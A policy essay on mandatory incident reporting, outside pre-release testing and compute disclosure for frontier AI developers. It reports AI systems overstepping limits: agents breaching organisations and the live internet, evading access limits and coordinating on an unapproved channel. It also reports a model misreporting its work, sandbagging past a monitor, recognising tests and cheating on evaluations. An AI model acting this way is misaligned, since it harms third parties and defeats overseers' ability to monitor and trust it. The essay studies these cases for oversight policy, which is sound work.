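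The EU's duty on frontier developers to report incidents is separate from the one that applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants (European Commission, 2025). A code of practice sets out the details for developers that sign it. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days if they reasonably suspect that their model caused it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that don't sign the code must still report "without undue delay", and can dispute with officials how long that allows.

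### When the clock starts

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Reporting duty in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Under the code, awareness of an incident that the model caused or may have caused | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Since August 2025 |
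| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | From January 2027 |

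New York, like the other two states, gives developers only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must report it to whichever authority can deal with it, such as the police.

The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. Suppose an alert on 1 March gives a company good reason to think it has lost control of a model, but its engineers need ten days to be certain. In New York, the company would have to report by 4 March. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only on 11 March, which would give it until 26 March.

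New York nearly adopted California's approach. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislative leaders got her to accept 72 hours and the "reasonable belief" test, which are now in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Reports written in three days will sometimes be wrong, but New York lets developers amend them. A mistaken warning withdrawn after a week usually does less damage than a three-week delay in reporting a real incident.

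New York requires every frontier developer to report incidents. But under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that rewrote the law, the attorney general can seek fines for a missing report only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers that fail to report face no fine under this provision. For larger ones, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

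### The delays of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long outsiders can wait to learn what happened. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the break-in took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

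On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI made two more disclosures in September. One, covered by the Associated Press, concerned agents that had probed US government websites. The other, covered by the Press Trust of India, concerned an agent in training that had got past limits on its internet access.

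| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer disclosed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Late July | Break-in at a platform that other companies use |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Three breaches; harmful code ran on 15 systems |
| OpenAI agents and US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | Agents probed the sites |
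| OpenAI agent in training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Agent contacted an outside chatbot; OpenAI stopped the run |

A reporting deadline couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. Even New York's rule would have given OpenAI until 23 July to report. A quick report could still have helped other platforms, which knew from Hugging Face that there was an attacker but not that the attack came from a developer's own test. It could also have led other developers to check that their test systems were properly closed off. California's 15-day deadline would have made no difference, because it would have run until 4 August and OpenAI disclosed its role before the end of July.

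Anthropic's breaches began about three months before the Hugging Face attack. If Anthropic knew of one by June, a warning to other developers might have led OpenAI to examine its own tests before July. But if Anthropic first found the breaches when it reviewed its records in July, only better monitoring could have produced an earlier warning, because all of these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. In either case, prompt notice couldn't have undone the breaches, but it could have reduced the time that harmful code stayed on the three organisations' systems.

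Earlier notice of the incident involving government websites would have let other agencies look for the same activity in their own records. The agent that contacted a chatbot seems to have harmed nobody, and OpenAI stopped the run itself, so a faster report would have protected few people directly. It would mainly have helped developers that rely on similar limits.

California's law probably didn't require a report of any of the four incidents. The accounts mention no deaths or injuries, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. The deception category might cover the Hugging Face agents, since METR found that they had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved, but this is arguable. Under the EU's code, the break-in would more plausibly count as a serious cybersecurity breach. So the disclosures of 2026 mostly show what companies will do voluntarily or under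 public pressure. A company would have faced less of that pressure if its victims hadn't noticed the incident.

### The developer as a witness

Mill thought society may compel a person to give evidence in court, and a developer with an incident log is much like a witness. Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in, but only OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done. A report like California's takes an employee perhaps a day, about as much time as a court asks of a witness. It mostly protects strangers who cannot get the information themselves.

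The comparison between developers and witnesses is imperfect because a witness to a stabbing testifies about someone else, while a developer may have to report its own mistake. Courts that compel testimony generally let witnesses refuse to answer questions that would incriminate them. A developer that refuses to report could therefore accept the comparison and claim the same exemption for reports of its own mistakes, which matter most.

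The US Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation can't invoke the privilege against self-incrimination. This seems right, because much of the case for the privilege is that it's cruel to make someone choose between incriminating himself, lying and going to prison for silence. A company can't suffer that cruelty, but an engineer who writes its incident report can. The law should therefore keep prosecutors from using the report against the engineer, unless the engineer lied in it.

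Some people and companies must also report on themselves. A driver who hits a parked car has to leave his name, even though doing so may help convict him, and the Supreme Court upheld such a law in *California v. Byers* (1971). A drug company in the United States has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about a serious and unexpected side effect of its product. In one respect, these are better comparisons for AI developers than the witness is, because the driver and the drug company chose an activity that can hurt others and know things about the harm that nobody else does.

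A court also summons a witness about a particular case, and a judge can excuse her if her evidence is irrelevant. A developer's duty to report is permanent, though, and nobody reviews whether each report is worth the trouble. That is a reason to keep the form short and drop categories that prove useless.

A careful developer that refuses to join may rarely have to incriminate itself by reporting an incident. If a common training method leads models to hide failed actions, the company did nothing wrong by using it, and reporting the problem is more like giving evidence as a witness than admitting guilt. The duty to report is much more uncomfortable for a company that ignored its own engineers' warnings, and the people harmed by that company have the strongest interest in learning what happened.

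### Lawsuits

Even a company with no right to silence can have good reason to fear the consequences of reporting an incident. The EU tries to reassure developers through its code of practice, whose signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing" (*Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's copy of the code). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with European rules on data breaches, under which a notice doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

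New York's law gives private people no right to sue over violations, and it allows a developer to argue that someone else caused the harm. But people can still sue under other laws. Keeping a report out of the public records doesn't stop a victim's lawyer from demanding the company's own documents once a case has begun.

A legislature could go further and bar the use of the report itself as evidence of fault, while still letting plaintiffs prove the underlying facts by other means. If the holdout's model broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital could still sue and use its own network records and the company's logs, but it could not quote the report to prove fault. Cancelling the hospital's claim altogether would be unfair, because the hospital would then have to absorb its losses to encourage the holdout to be honest.

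### Reports that teach attackers

The developer that refuses to take part also fears that criminals will learn from incident reports. A bare statement that a model deceived its monitor on 3 May is of almost no use to an attacker or to another developer. But a description detailed enough for another developer to repair the fault may also be detailed enough for an attacker to exploit it.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend the usual practice in computer security of first telling the people who can fix a weakness. They also think general facts about a risk can be made public safely, especially if other models have already shown it. Under this approach, the holdout would file a short statement with the state, give affected developers the technical details over a secure channel, and let officials publish a general account after the repairs.

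Hackers could still break into the government's database. Officials could reduce this risk by keeping only the short statements and leaving the details with the developer until somebody needs them. The remaining risk has to be weighed against the risk of not reporting. If five developers share a fault and only one knows about it, an attacker who has found the fault can keep exploiting it in the other four models, even if there is no report to steal. Secrecy helps most when nobody can repair the fault, so officials should have the power to delay the wider warning in that case.

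### A reason to look away

A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because it only has to report what it knows. Suppose reporting a fault would cost a company $2 million in legal fees and bad publicity. If the company never looks for the fault, there is a one-in-five chance that a victim exposes it, at a cost of $5 million. Not looking then costs $1 million on average, half as much as finding and reporting the fault. A $1 million fine if the fault is exposed would raise that average to only $1.2 million. The fine would have to exceed $5 million to make looking worthwhile.

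*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found that the way Japan governed nuclear power encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems continued despite formal compliance. A milder version of this could develop at a careful AI company. Its lawyers might start reviewing engineers' log entries while they were still being drafted, and the engineers would learn to record less.

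One remedy is to require companies to look for incidents. The EU's code partly does this by having signatories set up ways to track relevant information before an incident, since records may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices one. An auditor can more easily check whether monitoring software was running than whether a company reported everything it found. The other remedy is to make reporting cheaper. In the example, protection that cut the cost of reporting from $2 million to $800,000 would make looking worthwhile without any fine.

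### What aviation and cybersecurity suggest

American aviation uses both compulsory and voluntary reports. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can also send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration and has received roughly two million reports since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

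This division makes sense because an airline can hardly conceal a crash, whereas only the two pilots may know about a near miss. The number of reports suggests that people will admit mistakes if they trust the recipient, although it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented. It probably helps that NASA can't fine anyone. Illinois does nearly the opposite by sending each incident report to the attorney general, who also enforces the law. That may suit serious harms, but a company unsure whether it has to report a near miss will be tempted to decide that it doesn't.

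Most AI near misses are as easy to hide as those in a cockpit. But a pilot's report is one of about a hundred thousand filed each year, while there are only a handful of frontier developers, so rivals may guess which company an anonymous report describes. Voluntary reporting is therefore likely to work less well for AI than for aviation, even with the same protections.

The United States has moved from voluntary towards compulsory reporting of cyber incidents. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, once rules from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) take effect. In 2024 the agency estimated that its proposed rules would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over eleven years. It put the cost at $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2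 billion for the government, which together come to about $12,000 a report. If frontier developers filed a combined 50 reports a year and each cost ten times as much, the total would be $6 million a year.

CISA also runs programmes that warn companies, the step missing from the state AI laws. Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits of CISA's reporting rules probably far exceed the costs, but that judgement depends on estimates of the damage from cyberattacks, which vary widely.

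A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee reports. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence that compliance is low even when reporting bad reactions to vaccines is mandatory. They conclude that reporting may work better where those who report share an interest in reducing the risk, or where the law protects them. The evidence from these fields comes from experience rather than controlled trials, but it supports requiring reports of serious events and protecting people who report near misses.

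### Reports from users and staff

For AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Developers see what happens in training and across all their customers, so a gap in their reports is serious. A nurse may be the only person to notice that a model gives dangerous advice about one drug, but fining nurses for failing to report would be unreasonable. With both kinds of report, officials can learn about harms that legislators did not think to list and notice when users keep describing a problem that the developer has never mentioned.

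Many user reports will be mistaken, and somebody has to read them. California accepts reports from the public but doesn't require anyone to review them, so they may lose much of their value if the office that receives them is short of staff. Users also can't see incidents inside a company. The AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development can't detect these incidents either, because it relies mostly on news stories.

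Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer might be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested its product sufficiently before release, in a way that others could verify, and published a summary. The careful holdout would prefer this suggestion. The exemption would reward care, but an incident in a well-tested model is especially worth knowing about because it reveals something the tests missed. A shorter form or a longer deadline for minor incidents would be a safer reward.

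Officials can't tell from outside whether the holdout has reported everything in its log, so enforcement will often depend on the company's own staff. Since January 2026, California has protected employees from retaliation if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). An engineer on another team who discovers an unreported break-in may not be covered. Illinois also protects contractors and affiliates, and requires companies to set up anonymous internal channels, according to Mondaq.

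Many older whistleblower laws protect only people who report a violation of the law. Bommasani and colleagues note that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggest that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk. In the EU, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought existing protection too limited and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated, anonymous channel. Wider protection will bring some complaints from mistaken or aggrieved employees, which companies will have to spend time answering. But if managers at the holdout log a dangerous fault and decide not to report it, an engineer who knows about it may be the only person who can warn anyone else.

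## Compelling developers to submit models for testing

The careful holdout has an incident to report only after its model has done something wrong. Pre-deployment testing is meant to find the fault earlier, while the company can still fix the model or withhold it. Testing is also a greater burden on the company than reporting, because outsiders have to use the model themselves.

### How an outside test works

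When testing is voluntary, the developer decides how much access to give. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a productive case. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and learned about the system's architecture. Its team later found two security flaws in the released version. The team first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

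Other testers have had to hurry. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, couldn't complete some of its tests of whether the model can evade monitoring. However, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, credits OpenAI with letting the company evaluate the model in depth. No American or British law would have penalised OpenAI for giving any of these testers less access.

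Testers also have to choose what to measure. They usually test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network, by turning off its safeguards and telling it to try. They can also give it an ordinary task and watch whether it misbehaves without being told to. A model may do well on only one of these tests, since it could be able to break into networks but never do so unasked.

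The developer normally sees the results before the public does. OpenAI included AISI's main findings in Astra's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. After a bad result, the developer can retrain the model, limit who may use it, shelve it or release it anyway.

### Four degrees of compulsion

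People who favour "mandatory testing" may want any of four quite different rules.

| Degree | What the developer must do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test oneself | Evaluate its own model for serious dangers | Law in the EU; California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk |
| Admit outside testers | Let an independent body use the model before release | Australia plans a duty to allow independent evaluation |
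| Publish results | Tell the public what the tests found | California requires summaries of risk assessments |
| Wait for permission | Keep the model back until an official approves it | None of these governments requires it |

The degrees don't have to come in this order. California, for instance, requires some publication but doesn't make developers admit anyone.

Australia's plan followed an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. The government announced the plan on 10 November without a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for who is covered, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In the United States, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, a few weeks after the summer's breaches (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking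 powers*, 2026). The bills in Congress that would require evaluation before release haven't become law. Britain offers AISI's evaluations to companies but doesn't impose them, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has launched a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems independently.

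The holdout developer already tests its own models, so a duty to do so would change little for it. It objects once outsiders do the testing, because they may leak what they learn. Publishing the results could also embarrass it in front of customers and show rivals where its model is weak. Requiring the developer to wait for permission needs a much stronger justification, because an official could then stop it from selling anything.

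### What tests found in 2026

AISI based one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra on supply-chain attacks that models had recently carried out on real software projects. In these attacks, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. AISI gave Astra a difficult security exercise in a simulation to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. It told Astra that earlier attempts had failed and made it look as if someone had accidentally left the internet connected. Other language models produced all the responses, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

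Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, according to OpenAI's card. For example, it created fake identities and made useful contributions to a project so that the developers would trust it. When AISI reworded the exercise to rule out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

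Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives a higher figure from AISI's September account, in which Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, which may explain why the two figures differ. The comparison between models is probably more informative than either figure for Astra.

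OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its internal records and had both Astra and Sol carry out the next step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Both results can be correct, because few coding tasks give a model reason to attack strangers, whereas AISI designed its exercise to do so and ran it without the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's comparison would have thought that the new model was better behaved overall.

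Outside tests sometimes find nothing alarming. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. In April, it had also found no unprompted sabotage in any of the models it tested, but it thought the results of a harder version of the test, in which the model starts partway through a sabotage attempt, deserved close attention.

The most consequential tests of the year were internal ones, which led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned October release. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests found more deception than in the model's predecessor, and that in some of them the model misreported what it had done. The model also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. *OpenAI pulls the plug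 on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) adds that OpenAI would investigate the cause of the regression, and that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks.

The holdout could fairly cite this as a case of a company testing its own model and acting on the result, as the holdout has twice done itself. But the press reports include OpenAI's conclusion and omit the number of runs and the failure rates, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was much worse or only slightly worse than the Astra that OpenAI had already released. A duty to publish results by the day of release wouldn't help here, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1.

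The latest result came on 1 December. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

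Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution about the result. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the result does show that a government's best testers can misjudge when a capability will arrive by at least several months.

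### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

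Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes noticed mistakes in the environment. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the 60 attacks would matter much less. AISI thought it couldn't assume this, because other models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking.

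A model might also underperform on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI tested whether it could detect this by telling Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid being caught. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The test shows that Astra can hide deliberate errors when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried.

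Some results depend on how testers count refusals. Astra scored 63 per cent on a set of biology questions, below the 80 per cent expert baseline that OpenAI treats as a sign of danger. It had refused to answer many of the questions, and if refusals count as correct, on the theory that the model could have answered correctly, the score is 90 per cent. OpenAI took the cautious view, but a company in a hurry could defend the lower score.

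AISI likewise warned that one of its measurements might be too high because the model could have seen the problems in training. It reported in July that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

A bad result is therefore usually more informative than a good one. If a model breaks into Zero Energy, it can break into a network like that. If it fails to get in, it may have lacked time or the right tools. A passed test therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, but testing is still useful even though it misses some dangers.

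### Breaches during testing

A developer that refuses to submit its models has a better objection, which is that the government would be compelling an activity that is itself dangerous and has already harmed third parties. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models hacked real organisations during standard safety tests before release. In Anthropic's case, a mistake had left an outside party's test environment connected to the internet.

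Safety tests can still be dangerous when a government runs them. In late July AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. In a technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI states that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, did no real harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened an account on a code-sharing site and tried to win over the maintainer of a software project.

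Testers often run a more dangerous version of a model than customers get. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that neither of the two models AISI tested was commercially available in the tested configuration. Leaving the safeguards on would make the test safer, but testers would learn less about what a thief could do with the model.

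Isolation involves a similar trade-off. AISI's supply-chain test of Astra was safe because it used an entirely fake internet, but Astra sometimes detected that it was fake. A more realistic test would have given stronger evidence but put more people at risk. AISI has since added network controls and live monitoring, which should help with the most careless kind of mistake, accidentally leaving a connection open.

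This objection helps the holdout less than it might seem to, because the holdout's own safety team already runs dangerous tests. Its isolation may be weaker than a government laboratory's, and nobody outside can check. The danger already exists, and the state would be adding a second set of tests. But the state should at least hold outside testers to strict rules on isolation, make them report their own incidents, and compensate anyone their tests harm.

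### When a $2 million test is worth its cost

In a hypothetical case, a model may have a flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm. An outside test costs $2 million and catches half of such flaws in time for the developer to fix them.

| Chance that the model has the flaw | Expected harm without the test | Harm the test averts | Gain or loss after paying for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | $10 million | $8 million gain |
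| 0.4% | $4 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million loss |

Whether the test is worth its cost depends mainly on the chance of a flaw. At 2 per cent, the test would pay for itself even if it caught only one flaw in ten, far fewer than assumed. At 0.1 per cent, even a perfect test would avert only $1 million of harm and would cost $2 million. The size of the disaster also matters. If the flaw would cause $10 billion of harm, the test would avert $5 million even at 0.1 per cent. But people who agree on how bad a pandemic would be can easily disagree by a factor of 20 about the chance that a given model could start one.

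The calculation should also include the risk of the test itself. If each test carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a breach that does $500 million of damage, this risk adds $0.5 million to the expected cost. The test is then worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above 0.5 per cent, rather than 0.4 per cent.

The value of outside testing to the holdout depends on the chance that its own team has missed a flaw. Suppose its models start with a 2 per cent chance of the flaw and its team catches four flaws in five. That leaves a 0.4 per cent chance, and an outside test that caught half of the remaining flaws would just pay for itself. Outside testers who used the same methods as the holdout's team would probably catch far fewer than half, because they would tend to miss the same flaws. If they caught only one in ten, they would avert $0.4 million at a cost of $2 million.

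The holdout could therefore be right, if its tests are as good as it believes and the official ones merely repeat them. But outsiders can't check how good its tests are, so a rule for the whole class of developers may still be justified. The state can make the rule less wasteful by letting testers skip what a company has already done well, once they have checked its work.

### What outsiders add to the holdout's own tests

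Independent testing is useful even when a developer is honest. The holdout's engineers may be sincere and still share a blind spot, because the people who chose how to train a model also chose what to worry about. The American government team found its two flaws in ChatGPT Agent even though OpenAI tests its own products. The results on Astra are perhaps a better example. OpenAI and AISI asked roughly the same question, whether the model stays within its limits, and their answers pointed in opposite directions. An honest company that ran only its own tests would have had no reason to suspect such a problem.

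A shared test also lets people compare models. Astra completed attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing that GPT-5.5 never did so in the same simulation. Even outside testers can lose this benefit when they have more access to some models than to others. Apollo had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.5 because it hadn't been able to read the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

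Testing one company's model can also improve the tests used on others. AISI based its supply-chain exercise on earlier incidents, and says such information is valuable for assessing how models behave. Shared tests also save money. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost only $168, but that excludes five months of work building the network. If five developers each built their own network, they would do most of that work five times.

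These benefits to others can justify a test that would otherwise cost more than it averts. Suppose the holdout's model has only a 0.1 per cent chance of the flaw, so testing it averts $0.5 million. Suppose testers also learn enough from it to catch 52 per cent of flaws instead of 50 per cent in four other developers' models, each with a 2 per cent chance of having one. That improvement is worth $0.4 million per model, or $1.6 million in total. The test then averts $2.1 million, slightly more than it costs.

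The state may count that $1.6 million on the harm-prevention reading of Mill but not on the harm-causation reading, under which the test isn't worth imposing. So the argument for testing a truly careful developer resembles the argument for making it report incidents, but is somewhat weaker because testing costs the developer more.

### The comparison with drug approval

In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine, killed about a hundred people in the United States. Its manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poison without testing its safety, and no law required a test. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. Those who want the same rule for frontier AI can reasonably argue that a model that can break into a company's network should face at least as much scrutiny as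 a headache pill.

The case for controlling AI is in one way stronger than the case for drug approval, because a dangerous model threatens people who never chose to use it. A drug mostly endangers the patient who chooses to take it, so part of the reason for requiring approval is paternalistic.

Drug regulators know fairly well what would count as proof of safety, because they can compare volunteers who take a drug with others who take a placebo. Nobody has an equivalent test for frontier AI. OpenAI revised a system card six days after publication to stress that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI told the British government in November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace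 human control, calls for global action*. If developers had to prove safety before release and no test could prove it, the rule would either ban new models or leave the decision to an official's general impression.

Justifying a ban requires a much larger estimate of the danger than justifying a test does, because a ban gives up everything the model is good for. Some people would accept a ban until somebody can show that the product won't cause a catastrophe, and their position is consistent. But the 2 per cent chance in the example, which justifies spending $2 million on testing, wouldn't justify withholding a model worth $100 million to the public, since the expected harm without any test is only $20 million.

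Drug trials differ in two other ways. First, the volunteers agree to the risk, whereas the organisations that models hacked during tests in 2026 had not. Second, a drug stays the same after approval, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, and had a GPT-6.2 for AISI to test by the start of December. American drug reviews often take ten months, and a regulator that took that long over each model would still have been examining GPT-6 Astra when GPT-6.2 was ready for testing.

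A more modest rule would require the developer to open its model to inspection and wait until the testers' deadline, but not to get approval. The company could then release the model unless an official had found a specific danger and could defend that finding before a judge. This rule fits the presumption of liberty better than drug approval does, because the state would still have to justify a ban. It would have let OpenAI release GPT-6 Astra despite AISI's findings, unless an official could show that the safeguards in the public version were inadequate.

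### Delay, stolen weights and the power to refuse

A deadline for testers works only if there are enough testers. AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). At $2 million a test, that would pay for five tests a year, and OpenAI alone could use most of them. If Congress made testing compulsory without providing more money, testers would have to rush or developers would have to wait. Charging developers for the tests would be fairer than making them wait.

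The holdout also fears that its model's weights will be stolen. This is a serious worry because a thief could run the model without safeguards, but most outside tests don't require handing over the weights. Testers can use a model that stays on the company's computers. If they need to look inside it, they can work at the company under its security rules, as the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept would. If a law let officials demand a copy of the weights, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill might, lawmakers would need to explain why working on the premises wasn't enough. Every extra copy makes theft more likely, and a theft could do more harm than the flaw the testers were looking for.

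Internal use, which led to the attack on Hugging Face, needs a different testing schedule, because a company can't submit every partly trained model before its staff try it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use it. A legislature could require such checks and have outsiders inspect them periodically. This would protect third parties earlier than a test just before release and delay less of the company's work.

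The power to refuse a release is the hardest to protect from abuse. An official who can block a model can also punish a company whose chief executive has criticised the government, or favour a company that has been more helpful, just by asking for one more test. Large developers whose staff know the testers would also find it easier to win approval than newcomers would. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would limit these problems. A power only to require a test is harder to abuse, but an official could still use it to delay a release, so the deadline has to bind testers whatever their reason for being late.

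## Compelling developers to disclose computing power

Of the three duties, compute disclosure would be the least burdensome for a careful developer that does not want to join. The developer would not have to give outsiders access to its models or incident log, and its engineers already estimated its computing needs when they budgeted for the training run. But a compute figure has less to do with safety than a test result or an incident report, so it is less obvious why the state should be allowed to demand it.

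### How developers estimate the figure

A language model is trained on text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter (a number adjusted during training). Calculating the adjustments takes about four more operations per parameter. The total number of operations, or training compute, is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

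If the holdout developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens, at about six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is just over the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

The rule needs adjusting for many models. Some use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count. If the holdout's model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, far below the states' threshold and just above the EU's. If a model is trained on the same text twice, the tokens count twice. Very long documents add operations that the rule leaves out.

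Reinforcement learning also changes the calculation, because the model writes practice answers, using two operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on them, using six more. For a model with 10^12 parameters, doing this with 5 × 10^12 tokens would add 4 × 10^25 operations. A developer that had stopped initial training at 8 × 10^25 operations would then exceed the states' threshold, if the law counts later training, as California's does.

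Officials can check the result against the hardware. Suppose the holdout used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but achieving 40 per cent of that in practice. They would need about 174 days to perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the company reported half that many operations, it would have to explain how it used the chips for the other three months.

### Being covered and having to notify

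The thresholds in the state laws only help decide who is covered. A duty to notify goes further by requiring developers to tell an authority about their training runs.

| Law | What the threshold does | What developers must tell an authority about training |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, rescinded in January 2025 | Decided who had to report | Current and planned training of models above 10^26 |
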